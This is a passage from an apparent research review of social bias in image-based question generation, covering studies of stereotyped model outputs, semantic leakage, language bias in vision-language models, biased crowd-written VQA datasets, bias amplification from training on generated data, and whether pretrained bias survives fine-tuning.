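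*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined a model's answers because a difference in scores doesn't always change the answer. The model could also answer that the text didn't give enough information. When UnifiedQA wrongly chose a person instead, its choice matched a stereotype about 77 percent of the time. In one set of questions about two students' rooms, it answered that the obese student's room was the sloppy one 80.1 percent of the time, and never chose the other student. That set had only 72 examples, but the overall result covers nine kinds of bias. Wording also mattered in *SocialStigmaQA* (2023), which tested Flan-T5-XXL, another large T5 model. When "no" was the biased answer, changing the prompt style lowered the share of biased answers from 84 to 47 percent.

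These results no longer describe the best language models. They still matter for question generation because developers continue to use T5, as Nguyen and colleagues did in 2026 to turn captions into questions.

It is less clear that bias in a model's answers predicts bias in other text it writes. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, tested this by turning the BBQ questions into story openings. They replaced the two people's descriptions with "one" and "the other" and had ten language models continue the stories. They then used GPT-4 to classify who ended up in the stereotyped role. In English, the models put people in stereotyped roles more often than in the reverse roles, by 10 to 18 percentage points. But the correlation between bias in a model's answers and bias in its stories was close to zero in English and slightly negative in Korean.

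A modest relationship could still exist, since there were only ten models and their story scores were fairly similar. But a good score on BBQ or UnQover may not carry over to the questions a model writes, so a team choosing a model for this task would do better to test those questions directly.

### When an object nearby changes the guess

Most of these tests give a model stated or implied information about a person and then check what it infers. A detailed description of a photograph may also mention things that have nothing to do with the person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) studied whether such details affect what a language model writes, an effect they call semantic leakage. In a known example, a model is told that someone likes yellow and then writes that the person is a school bus driver.

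Researchers first tested whether leakage occurs only when the detail belongs to the person the model is asked about. In their prompts, Henry liked koalas, and the model had to name either Henry's favorite food or Michael's. They measured leakage by how often the answer was closer in meaning to "koalas" than the answer given when the prompt didn't mention koalas. All nine models showed leakage when asked about Michael, and four showed more of it than when asked about Henry.

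To test for gender bias, the team chose 124 concepts stereotypically associated with one gender, such as cosmetics stores and hardware stores. In the direct condition, the person interacted with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the person was only near it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). A control prompt did not mention the concept ("Someone was walking down the street"). The model had to give the person's likely gender.

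The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 to 34.8 percent when a concept associated with women was merely nearby. Across all concepts, the shift in the indirect condition was 73 percent as large as in the direct condition.

Chen and colleagues also examined four models without asking about gender. They gave each model only the first sentence and compared the probabilities that the next word would be a female or a male pronoun. The concept shifted the log-odds toward the stereotyped gender by 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one. The indirect shift was 81 percent as large as the direct one, and enough to nearly double the odds.

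This second test is closer to question generation, because a question generator may also have to choose a pronoun without having to justify it. If a captioner writes "a person waiting for a bus outside a cosmetics store", leakage would make "Where is she going?" more likely, even though the store doesn't indicate the person's gender. A more detailed caption could therefore add bias as well as useful information.

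The experiments used no images, only text prompts of a sentence or two, and the effect might be weaker when a caption mentions many objects. Neutral concepts also shifted the pronouns slightly toward "she", so the control prompts were not a perfect baseline. Eight of the nine models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

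### When language expectations override the image

An end-to-end system can compare its words with the picture, but it doesn't always do so successfully. Researchers often call this problem "language bias": a vision-language model relies too much on the text and too little on the image. This is different from social bias, since a model that calls a soccer match volleyball shows language bias without treating any group unfairly. Social bias can also occur when a model has read the pictures correctly, as may happen when it asks a male chef about his recipe and a female chef about her children. The two problems occurred together in VL-BERT, an early vision-language model, and may do so when newer models default to calling people men.

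*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures language bias by giving models an image and a sentence with a missing word. In one example, the sentence is "Some women are playing ___ on the beach", and the image shows the women playing soccer while some men play volleyball. A model may still answer "volleyball", because that word is more likely given the sentence alone.

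To measure how strongly the text points to the wrong word, they removed the image and calculated

$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\hat w\mid x)}{P(\hat w\mid x)+P(w^{*}\mid x)}$$

where *x* is the sentence, *ŵ* is the word the model chooses from the text alone and *w*\* is the correct word. If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.45 and "soccer" 0.05, the score is 0.9.

In all five vision-language models, higher scores went with fewer correct answers once the image was restored (regression coefficients ranged from −1.61 to −3.71 on the log-odds scale). Part of this relationship comes from the measure itself. If the text alone leads to the correct word, *ŵ* and *w*\* are the same and the score is exactly 0.5. A higher score means that the text alone led to a different word, and those cases are naturally harder.

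A more informative test first asked the models simpler questions about each picture, such as whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were playing soccer, and whether the women were playing volleyball. Some models answered all of these correctly and still put the wrong word in the sentence. When the simpler answers were all correct, accuracy was between 1.8 and 7.8 percentage points lower for cases with a language score of 0.99 or more than for the rest. All five models showed a drop, but the size of the largest is very uncertain because it comes from ten errors in 99 high-scoring cases and one error in 43 others. Fang and colleagues also report that larger models were better at using the image to override the text.

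Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, looked for the cause in training. Their measure is the change in the probability of an answer *y* when the model sees the instruction *x* but no image:

$$\text{text-only gain}=\log P_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)-\log P_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives the answer, before or after some training. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gain was almost identical to the gain with the image throughout instruction tuning, the stage in which a vision-language model learns to respond to requests. Chen and Li conclude that the model improved mainly by learning from the text. The model may instead have been learning the usual style and length of an answer, which would raise both probabilities equally even if it used the image well.

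The results of their remedy give their view some support. When they penalized this kind of gain during a later stage of training, the model's rate of made-up content on one test fell by 27 percent. Neither study measured social bias, so it is unknown whether the same remedy would make questions about men and women more alike.

### Text that changes with the reader

Bias in a question can also depend on who is being asked. Yeh and colleagues intended their questions for uses such as companion robots and reminiscence therapy, where the system may know who is looking at the photographs. It could then ask a grandfather about his career and a grandmother about her children, even if both were looking at the same photographs.

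No study in this area appears to have tested that, but there is evidence from other kinds of text. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told language models that they were teaching a student with a characteristic such as "low-income", "Hispanic" or "female". In one task, the models chose among ready-made explanations of different difficulty. In another, they wrote their own explanations, and the researchers estimated the school grade needed to read them.

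All three main models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, treated students differently. When they wrote their own explanations, the differences by income, disability and national origin followed common stereotypes. The content of the explanations also changed. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student as a trade of apples for oranges, but for a high-income student it mentioned international business and investments. It also suggested that a Hispanic student might have a personal connection to border security.

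Weissburg and colleagues report that bias was largest for income and disability, and smallest for gender and race. This ranking is hard to interpret because each score is a group's difference from the average divided by the spread among the groups in its category. Taken literally, this formula would give a category with two groups the same score whether the groups differed slightly or greatly. The individual examples are better evidence that the reader's identity affects the text than the ranking is of which identities matter most.

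A larger and more recent experiment kept everything the same except whether a bedtime story was for a daughter or a son. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, analyzed 62,873 stories from 16 language models. The prompts also varied the storyteller, such as a mother or uncle, and the family's country of origin, with 35 countries in all. The researchers counted words from published lists associated with different traits:

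| Type of word | Frequency in stories for sons, compared with daughters |
|---|---|
| Agency (acting and achieving) | +8.5% |
| Communion (caring and belonging) | −6.7% |
| High ability | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | +18.9% |
| High sociability | −14.4% |

The differences in agency and communion went in the same direction for every country and every kind of storyteller. They are modest in any one story, but a family using such a system every night would hear many. A question generator could have a similar effect if it asked boys what the person in the picture will do next and girls how the person feels.

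The word counts covered every character, and the main character may not share the listening child's gender, so the counts don't necessarily mean that boys got more active heroes. When three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, their ratings of warmth matched the communion counts fairly well (correlation of 0.67). For agency, the correlation was only 0.25, and the uncertainty range included zero. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their main results as differences in vocabulary. An audit of questions would need human readers for the same reason.

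## Bias in the human-written questions used for training

In most projects, people wrote the questions used to fine-tune the generator. If they tended to ask what a man in a photograph was building but what a woman was wearing, the generator could learn this habit even if its pretrained parts had no bias. How strongly it learned the habit would also depend on what those parts had learned earlier.

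### An audit of five datasets

In *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia audited five datasets used to train models that answer questions about images. The datasets show what people ask when paid to write questions about photographs, although the models trained on them don't ask questions themselves.

The researchers sorted the questions by gender with two lists of words. One list had words for women, such as "woman", "she" and "waitress", and the other had words for men, such as "man", "he" and "cowboy". A question counted as being about women or men if it had words from only that list. They left out questions with words from both lists and questions with words from neither, such as "What is the skater holding?" To find questions about race, they searched for the words "race" and "ethnicity". They also read more than 300 samples from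 each dataset to look for stereotypes.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Questions about men per question about women | Questions with "race" or "ethnicity", per 100,000 | Stereotyped samples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | Crowd workers, with instructions not to speculate | 2.0 | 36 | Yes |
| Visual7W | Crowd workers, with similar instructions and a second check | 2.1 | 23 | No |
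| VQA 2.0 | Crowd workers | 2.1 | 121 | Yes |
| OK-VQA | Crowd workers | 2.0 | 214 | Yes |
| GQA | Software | 1.7 | 2 | No |

The rates for race come from the paper's counts, because two of its printed percentages don't match them.

The photographs probably explain most of the imbalance between questions about men and questions about women. All five datasets draw on COCO, which has more than twice as many images of men as of women, so the writers may have asked about each at similar rates per image. A generator trained on these questions would still have only about half as many questions about women as about men.

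The answers differ more. In VQA 2.0, "skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women. To allow for the larger number of questions about men, the researchers adapted the bias score that Zhao and colleagues had used for activities:

$$BS(a,q_m)=\frac{c(a,q_m)}{c(a,q_m)+r\,c(a,q_w)}$$

Here *c* is the number of times the answer *a* occurs with questions about men (*q<sub>m</sub>*) or women (*q<sub>w</sub>*), and *r* is the ratio of questions about men to questions about women. A score of 0.5 means the answer is equally common for men and women. In VQA 2.0, *r* is about 2.05, so skateboarding scores 835 / (835 + 2.05 × 60), or 0.87. Sports make up many of the answers that lean most toward men but none of those that lean most toward women.

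A question generator doesn't learn these answers unless its developers supply them, so the topics of the questions are more relevant. The researchers could compare topics only in OK-VQA, which sorts its questions into ten categories. Science and technology skewed most toward men, followed by vehicles and sports. Weather, cooking, and a category that combines geography, history, language and culture skewed toward women. But this comparison uses only 868 questions about men and 443 about women. It also can't show whether the skew comes from the writers' habits or from the photographs, since people will ask about more men on motorcycles if more of the motorcyclists in the pictures are men.

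The racial results have a similar limitation. Among the answers in VQA 2.0, "White" or "Caucasian" was 3.45 times as common as "Black" or "African". When annotators gave a nationality along with "Black" or "African", it was American about 65 percent of the time, which the researchers interpret as a US-centered view. Some individual questions are clearer evidence of bias, such as one about what causes a girl's skin to be so dark, which presupposes that lighter skin is normal.

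### Why open-ended questions may be riskier

The stereotyped samples tended to involve questions that couldn't be answered from the picture. Asked what two women were talking about, some annotators answered "men", "hair" or "shopping". In another sample, the answer to why a woman was surfing was "to burn off calories". The researchers suggest that annotators with no visual evidence relied on their preconceptions. They didn't report how often this happened. Finding no stereotypes in about 300 samples doesn't rule them out, because even if the samples were random, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent.

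This finding matters because many question generators learn from questions that can't be answered from the picture alone. Mostafazadeh and colleagues excluded questions that people can answer just by looking, and Yeh and colleagues write that an engaging question "asks about things behind the scenes". Their training data is therefore probably more prone to stereotypes than a set of questions about colors and positions would be, but this is an inference because the audit covered neither dataset.

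Most of the stereotypes in the audit were in the answers, so a generator trained only on questions would never encounter those. "What are these women talking about?", for example, is harmless without the answer "shopping". However, people often have to imagine something about a scene before they can ask an open-ended question about it, and their assumptions can affect the wording. One question in the audit, "Is she a mother or coach?", offers only two roles, and another asks for a woman's measurements.

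### The people who wrote the Multi-VQG questions

Yeh and colleagues hired 878 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid $0.20 per task. The workers had to be in the United States, have finished at least 3,000 earlier tasks and have an acceptance rate of at least 98 percent. They wrote about 36 questions each on average, but one worker wrote 1,249, or 4 percent of the dataset. If that worker habitually asked about women's families, for example, it could noticeably affect the data. The paper doesn't report the workers' gender, age or ethnicity.

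Each worker first listed the five most important objects or events in the photographs, then described the sequence, and finally wrote a question based on the description. The question had to be one they would post on Twitter to expand the conversation. The description was meant to help workers find a story behind the pictures, but it can also introduce stereotypes, because a story often needs relationships and motives that photographs don't show. A worker who has described a woman at a barbecue as someone's wife may well ask a question that assumes she is. One two-stage system was also trained on the descriptions in both stages, so such an assumption could affect its captions as well as its questions.

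The instructions led workers to write longer questions with more abstract nouns. For 200 images from the 2016 dataset of Mostafazadeh and colleagues, the workers' questions averaged about 12 words, compared with 7 for the original questions.

Many of the questions may not refer to anyone in the pictures, since common openings include "Have you ever", "Do you like" and "Do you think". Sorting questions by gender words would miss any bias in one such as "Have you ever been to a beer tasting?", because the bias would lie in which photographs prompted it. The 30 most frequent words in the dataset include "man" but not "woman". This fits the imbalance in the other datasets but is weak evidence, because the paper gives no counts and workers may have used words such as "bride" for many of the women.

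Yeh and colleagues concede that their workers don't represent the users of Twitter or similar sites. They add that workers who want their work approved may write more formally or politely than people do on social media. This politeness may have kept out some openly offensive questions, but it would do little to prevent an imbalance in topics.

### How interviewers treat women and men

Interviews make it easier to separate the asker's habits from the material, because every candidate is in the same kind of interview. *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews* covers 51,278 questions from 888 practice interviews that 14 coaching institutes posted on YouTube. The candidates were 581 men and 307 women, and the women's exam ranks were at least as good as the men's.

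The researchers used a language model to represent each question as a vector and grouped similar questions into 20 topics. Gender equality accounted for 4.19 percent of the questions to women and 1.43 percent to men. The other gaps were much smaller. For example, engineering and technology accounted for 4.78 percent of the questions to women and 5.96 percent to men. In one pair of interviews from the same institute, the panel asked a woman about who looked after her children in her absence and a man about how India now defines the poverty line.

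The researchers also trained a classifier to guess from a question whether the candidate was a man or a woman. It was right 58 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent in control tests that randomly split questions put to one gender into two groups. The questions therefore differed systematically between men and women, but a typical question revealed little about the candidate's gender. Some of the difference may reflect the candidates' backgrounds, since a panel would have reason to ask more men about engineering if more men had studied it.

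Like the tennis players in the interviews, the candidates were answering questions about themselves, whereas a question about a photograph is usually put to someone other than the person pictured. The result is therefore most relevant to systems that know who their user is.

Language models may have learned the same pattern. The researchers gave three models the transcripts and asked them to guess each candidate's gender and explain why. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed "female" and cited a question about workplace sexual harassment, "a topic often directed at female candidates". A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its guess, but the example suggests that a question generator built on such a model could associate topics with gender even without biased fine-tuning data.

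### When machine output becomes training data

Using software instead of crowd workers to write questions removes some sources of bias and can add others. GQA's software filled in templates using scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and the relationships between them. This leaves little room for speculation, which may be why the audit found no stereotyped samples in GQA. But GQA had 1.7 questions about men for each question about women, and its answers were also skewed. Skating and surfing were associated more with men, and umbrellas, sofas and posing more with women.

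Newer systems, such as *Text-VQA Aug*, often use language models to write the questions, and these models can add stereotypes of their own. The closest measurements are of captions. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared COCO's human-written captions with three sets that AI models had made more detailed, then fine-tuned the captioning model BLIP on each set. One of its measures was based on leakage, which is how well a classifier can guess a person's gender from a caption with gendered words such as "woman" and "he" masked.

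| Training captions | Leakage above human captions: training set | Leakage above human captions: trained model | Trained model's gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0 | 5.5 | 3.1% |
| CapsFusion | 1.2 | 6.3 | 4.2% |
| FuseCap | 14.3 | 17.3 | 4.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 17.4 | 14.3 | 3.4% |

Models trained on AI-enriched captions had more leakage and made more gender errors than the model trained on human captions. Training itself added 5.5 points of leakage with human captions and less with each AI-enriched set, so most of the extra leakage came from the AI-enriched text. Some of that leakage may be harmless. ShareGPT4V's captions averaged 166 words, compared with 11 for the human captions, so they gave the classifier many more clues, including accurate ones.

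Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested generated images instead. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make images from the original captions, then replaced the real training images with these in steps of 20 percentage points, up to 100 percent. As the share of generated images rose, a CLIP-type model's gender gap in image search narrowed on one test set, while its gap between age groups widened. About half of the results for this model showed no clear trend.

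There was also no trend in gender leakage for the two captioning models. Leakage of skin tone rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one of them, but in the other it was 2.2 both with only real images and with only generated ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated images may have been no more lopsided than the originals, and that blurry faces may have hidden gender and age. All the captions were the original ones, so we can learn little from the experiment about training on generated questions. Chen and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own output.

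Recent studies that tested this have found larger effects. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) trained medical image generators on images that earlier generations of the generators had produced. The share of men rose from 53 percent in the real images to 70 percent by the fourth generation.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar experiment with text. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then had it write new ones for the next round of training. After each round, the model had to choose between two professions for human-written biographies it hadn't trained on. For each profession, the researchers subtracted its accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They combined the differences as

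$$\text{gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\left(\text{accuracy}_{c,\text{men}}-\text{accuracy}_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}$$

After training on the human-written biographies, the gap was 13.2 percentage points. When the model trained on its own continuations of the openings of real biographies, the gap rose to 15.8 points after one round and 19.4 after five. With repeated training on only the human-written biographies, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so extra training alone doesn't explain the increase.

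The result differed when the model instead wrote whole biographies from three examples. The gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. Even then, the difference between women and men had grown much larger in some professions. The model was 9 points better at recognizing female nurses than male nurses before the first round of generated text, and 29 points better after the fifth.

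Mixing generated text with real text doesn't necessarily prevent this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of real biographies and biographies it had generated, with the generated ones making up 5 to 50 percent of the total. Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's. Most of the prompts deliberately asked for biased text, which limits what this shows about ordinary use. But in a separate test of hiring recommendations, text from a prompt with no gender cues led to the largest disparities.

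These results are a reason to check systems that train on their own questions, such as the one by Liang and colleagues. In both 2026 text experiments, the gap had already grown after one round. It is unknown whether the same happens with questions about images.

### Three proposals for dataset builders

Reading every question by hand would be the most thorough way to remove harmful samples, but it is too expensive for large datasets. *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* therefore proposes three cheaper measures:

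- Train a model to detect questions that the image can't answer, and use it to filter the data before people check it.
- Give annotators ethical instructions as well as technical ones.
- Set up a platform where users can report harmful samples for review.

The paper doesn't test any of these, but its comparison of datasets offers some indirect evidence. Visual Genome and Visual7W both instructed writers to avoid speculative questions, but Visual7W also had other annotators check whether an average person could answer each question. Only Visual Genome had stereotyped samples, which suggests that adding a check works better than instructions alone, although neither dataset's instructions were about ethics. The evidence on racial questions is weaker than the paper implies. The paper attributes Visual7W's low rate to filtering, but by its counts Visual Genome's rate wasn't much higher (36 per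 100,000, compared with 23).

The first proposal suits datasets for answering models much better than datasets for question generators, which often need questions that the image can't answer. A better filter for question generators would keep open-ended questions and remove those that make unsupported assumptions about a person, but it would be harder to automate.

Ethical instructions would be easier to adopt than a reporting platform. Multi-VQG's workers already followed a three-step procedure, and its builders could have added a warning against guessing people's jobs or relationships. A reporting platform could catch a question about a woman's measurements, but probably not an imbalance in topics, since each question may look harmless on its own.

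## Whether pretrained bias survives fine-tuning

Biased questions in the fine-tuning data can bias a generator whose components were unbiased. It is harder to predict whether a stereotype that a component has already learned will survive fine-tuning on questions that don't contain it. If it does survive, developers have to choose or repair their components carefully, but if fine-tuning replaces it, they can concentrate on the questions.

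Researchers call it bias transfer when pretraining bias causes downstream bias. Two 2025 studies of CLIP-type models seem to disagree about whether this happens. One measured which words and pictures a model retrieved, the other measured answers and captions, and neither measured generated questions.

### When the model's parameters stay the same

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two CLIP models and BLIP-2 without retraining any of them. (Their comparison of 131 CLIP models is a separate study.) One of their experiments worked as follows:

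1. They took 1,000 face photographs of one group, such as Black women.
2. For each photograph, they calculated how much closer its vector was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. This was the measure of pretraining bias.
3. They used the photograph as a search query and retrieved the 500 closest of about 20,000 words, each with a human rating for pleasantness.
4. They averaged the ratings of those 500 words. This was the measure of downstream bias.
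5. They ranked the photographs by each measure and calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

They repeated this for six groups defined by race and gender. They also searched for pictures using words, and in some versions measured how often a search returned each group. Across 114 analyses, the average correlation was 0.83. Forty-two of these were checks that didn't involve social bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, but the average without them is almost the same.

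The high correlation is not very surprising, because both measures come from the same vectors. A photograph that is closer to "abusive" than to "happy" will tend to retrieve words like "abusive". Ghate and colleagues reply that the link isn't automatic, since its strength varied. In BLIP-2, for example, one correlation was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men. Still, the experiment mainly shows that an encoder's associations affect its search results when nothing comes between the two.

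The correlation also compares photographs within one group, so it could be high even if the model treated all the groups equally. The evidence of unequal treatment is the difference in average pretraining bias scores, which were −1.43 for Black women, 0.45 for white women and 1.21 for Asian women on a standardized scale.

Bias can also persist when people prompt a language model instead of retraining it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four language models sentences that mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and tested which occupation each model matched with the pronoun. They scored each of 40 occupations by how often the model chose it for a male pronoun minus how often it chose it for a female one. They calculated the scores first by comparing the probabilities of possible continuations, and then with a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation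 between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for every model.

A correlation this high means that the pattern of bias stayed the same, but its size may still have changed. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell from 22 to 10 percentage points with a simple prompt, even though most occupations that leaned male or female before still did. In question-answering tests, the correlation was weaker for some other characteristics, and was as low as 0.42 for nationality.

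### Ten CLIP models attached to one language model

*From Global to Local* examined what happens when developers build a larger system around CLIP. The researchers measured bias in 29 CLIP models and chose ten with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to Phi-3, a small language model. They froze both models, leaving their parameters unchanged, and trained only the small connector between them. All ten systems had the same training data and settings.

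One of their two measures of pretraining bias was how unevenly CLIP matched photographs of different groups with the right captions. The other started from a description such as "a smart person" and retrieved the 1,000 face photographs that CLIP considered the best match. It then compared each group's share of the results, *f*, with its share of all the photographs, *f*′:

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_{a}\,\log\frac{f_a}{f'_a}$$

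If a group made up 20 percent of the photographs but 40 percent of the results, its value would be log 2, or about 0.69. The overall score is the value for the most overrepresented group, averaged over several descriptions.

To measure downstream bias, the researchers had the ten systems answer human-written questions and write captions. They measured differences in quality between groups, leakage in the captions, and bias amplification in the answers. They calculated 28 correlations between the two kinds of bias. None was statistically significant, and most were weak. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the complete system. A CLIP model that did better on photographs of lighter-skinned people didn't necessarily produce a system that did so.

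The 28 negative results are weaker evidence against bias transfer than their number might suggest. With only ten systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

The researchers suggest this happened because the connectors learned to fit the same language model, so ten different encoders ended up supplying it with similar information. To test this, they calculated how similar each model's representations of each pair of photographs were, then compared these similarities between models. The average agreement rose from 0.940 for the original CLIP models to 0.994 after the connectors.

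That result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. They measure agreement by the cosine between two lists of numbers. If both lists are mostly positive, the cosine can be high even when the models differ on which photographs are most alike. If the connectors made all photographs look more alike, that alone would raise the score.

Even if the systems did converge, they may have converged on a biased result. All ten used Phi-3, so any stereotype in Phi-3 would affect all of them, and comparing them couldn't reveal it. The study therefore tests whether a less biased CLIP model leads to a less biased system, but not whether the language model's bias survives fine-tuning.

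### An extra round of gender-neutral pretraining

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, deliberately changed the pretraining. They used two versions each of the vision-language models LXMERT and ALBEF, and one of BLIP, the model that Mi and colleagues later used to generate questions. To measure pretraining bias in LXMERT and ALBEF, they masked gendered words in captions, as in "A ___ walking ___ dog", and had the model fill them in with the help of the image. They checked whether the words it filled in strengthened the links between gender and 100 common nouns.

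Next, they pretrained each model for an extra epoch (one pass through a set of training data), replacing words such as "woman" in the captions with neutral ones such as "person". They gradually raised the chance of a neutral caption from 15 to 100 percent, because they expected a sudden switch to make the model forget what it had learned. For comparison, they also ran an extra epoch with the ordinary captions.

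The treatment changed the pretrained models. One LXMERT model filled the blanks with neutral words about 37 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. But after fine-tuning on question answering, the treatment had no consistent effect on bias amplification. In answers to questions from GQA, for example, amplification fell in an ALBEF model and rose in BLIP. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias amplification before and after fine-tuning are independent.

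Calling the two kinds of bias "independent" is a strong claim to base on a comparison of five models and their gender-neutral versions, mostly with one run each. It is safer to conclude that reducing the first kind of bias didn't reliably reduce the second.

The extra epoch generally made accuracy on VQA v2 more equal across questions about men, women and people of unstated gender. In one LXMERT model, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank by 4.5 percentage points. Overall accuracy on these questions changed by no more than 0.3 points in ALBEF and BLIP.

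Performance fell more on other tasks. One LXMERT model's success at finding the right image for a caption fell from 54.4 to 50.2 percent. One ALBEF model's accuracy at judging whether a sentence described a pair of images fell from 82.4 to 52.3 percent, which is close to chance. Fifteen attempts with different random starting points didn't fix this, and the researchers couldn't explain the failure.

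For a question generator, the benefit might not last. This treatment might make a model more likely to generate questions about what "the person" is doing, but fine-tuning on questions that contain "man" and "woman" could quickly bring the gendered words back.

### How much data it takes to overwrite a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, examined under what conditions fine-tuning removes a bias. Their networks labeled photographs and produced no text. They first trained one network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, to make it very sensitive to gender, and three others to recognize hats, bangs and chubby faces for comparison. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images to recognize one of 11 other features, such as earrings.

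The researchers measured bias by comparing how often the network detected a feature that wasn't there in women and in men. For seven of the 11 features, the network pretrained on gender ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other networks. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased than all of them. Bias was more likely to survive when the feature was strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data, and when the feature was harder to see than the person's gender.

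The choice of pretrained network mattered less with more fine-tuning data. It stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and at about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see.

Changing the mix of images could also reduce the bias. In one experiment, women made up 20 percent of the people with bags under their eyes, in both the fine-tuning data and the test data. The researchers fine-tuned MoCo, a publicly available pretrained network, and then repeated the process with a larger share of women in the fine-tuning data only:

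| Women's share of fine-tuning images with eye bags | Chance of ranking a photo with eye bags above one without | Extra false detections in men, compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Giving existing images more or less weight instead of collecting new ones also reduced the bias, but by less. At 40 percent, the gap was 17 points.

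A similar approach worked when the pretraining data had left out some kinds of image. Researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, and fine-tuned it on 128 images, 10 percent of them from Dollar Street, a more geographically diverse set. It recognized only 8.4 percent of objects in Dollar Street. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20 percent, a change of about 13 images, increased accuracy to 21.7 percent. This helped more than switching to a network with more diverse pretraining, which reached 13.1 percent with the original mix.

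The researchers let every layer of the network change, so they describe their results as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can do. They suggest that an earlier study found more persistent biases because it froze some layers.

### Evidence from models that classify text

Research on text models also supports the idea that fine-tuning data matters more than pretraining. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Both are classification tasks, so the model chose labels rather than generating text.

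Adding random noise to the model before fine-tuning, applying an algorithm designed to remove bias, or skipping pretraining by starting from random parameters had little effect on bias in the occupation task. However strongly the algorithm was applied, the model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. Even without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same (correlation of 0.93).

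In the ordinary pretrained model, pretraining bias and downstream bias did go together, with a correlation of 0.43 for biographies. To find out why, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$\log R_{m,y}=\beta_0+\beta_1U_{m,y,s}+\beta_2\pi_y+f_s+c_m$$

Here *R* is the model's accuracy on "she" biographies in occupation *y* divided by its accuracy on "he" biographies. *U* is the pretraining bias, measured with sentences such as "she is a nurse", and *π* is the share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data. The last two terms adjust for the sentence template *s* and the version of the model *m*. A 10 percent increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the accuracy ratio. A change in pretraining bias as large as the one the debiasing algorithm produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in the ratio.

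When the researchers balanced the fine-tuning data so that each occupation had equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies, the pattern of bias hardly changed (correlation of 0.94 with the original). The number of women in the data only roughly indicated what the model learned from the biographies, which could also differ in their wording.

The toxic-comment task provides the best evidence in this study that pretraining bias can survive fine-tuning. Some models labelled harmless comments as toxic because the comments contained words such as "gay". The researchers removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms. The original pattern of bias then disappeared without pretraining (correlation of 0.09) but remained almost intact with it (0.93), presumably because RoBERTa had learned how people use these words online during pretraining.

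Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments with BERT and also found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than pretraining bias. Balancing the biographies again failed to reduce bias, but when they deleted the 75 words most closely associated with "he" or "she", bias fell in every occupation. Deleting such words would be harder with questions, because words such as "bride" and "mother" may be what the question is about.

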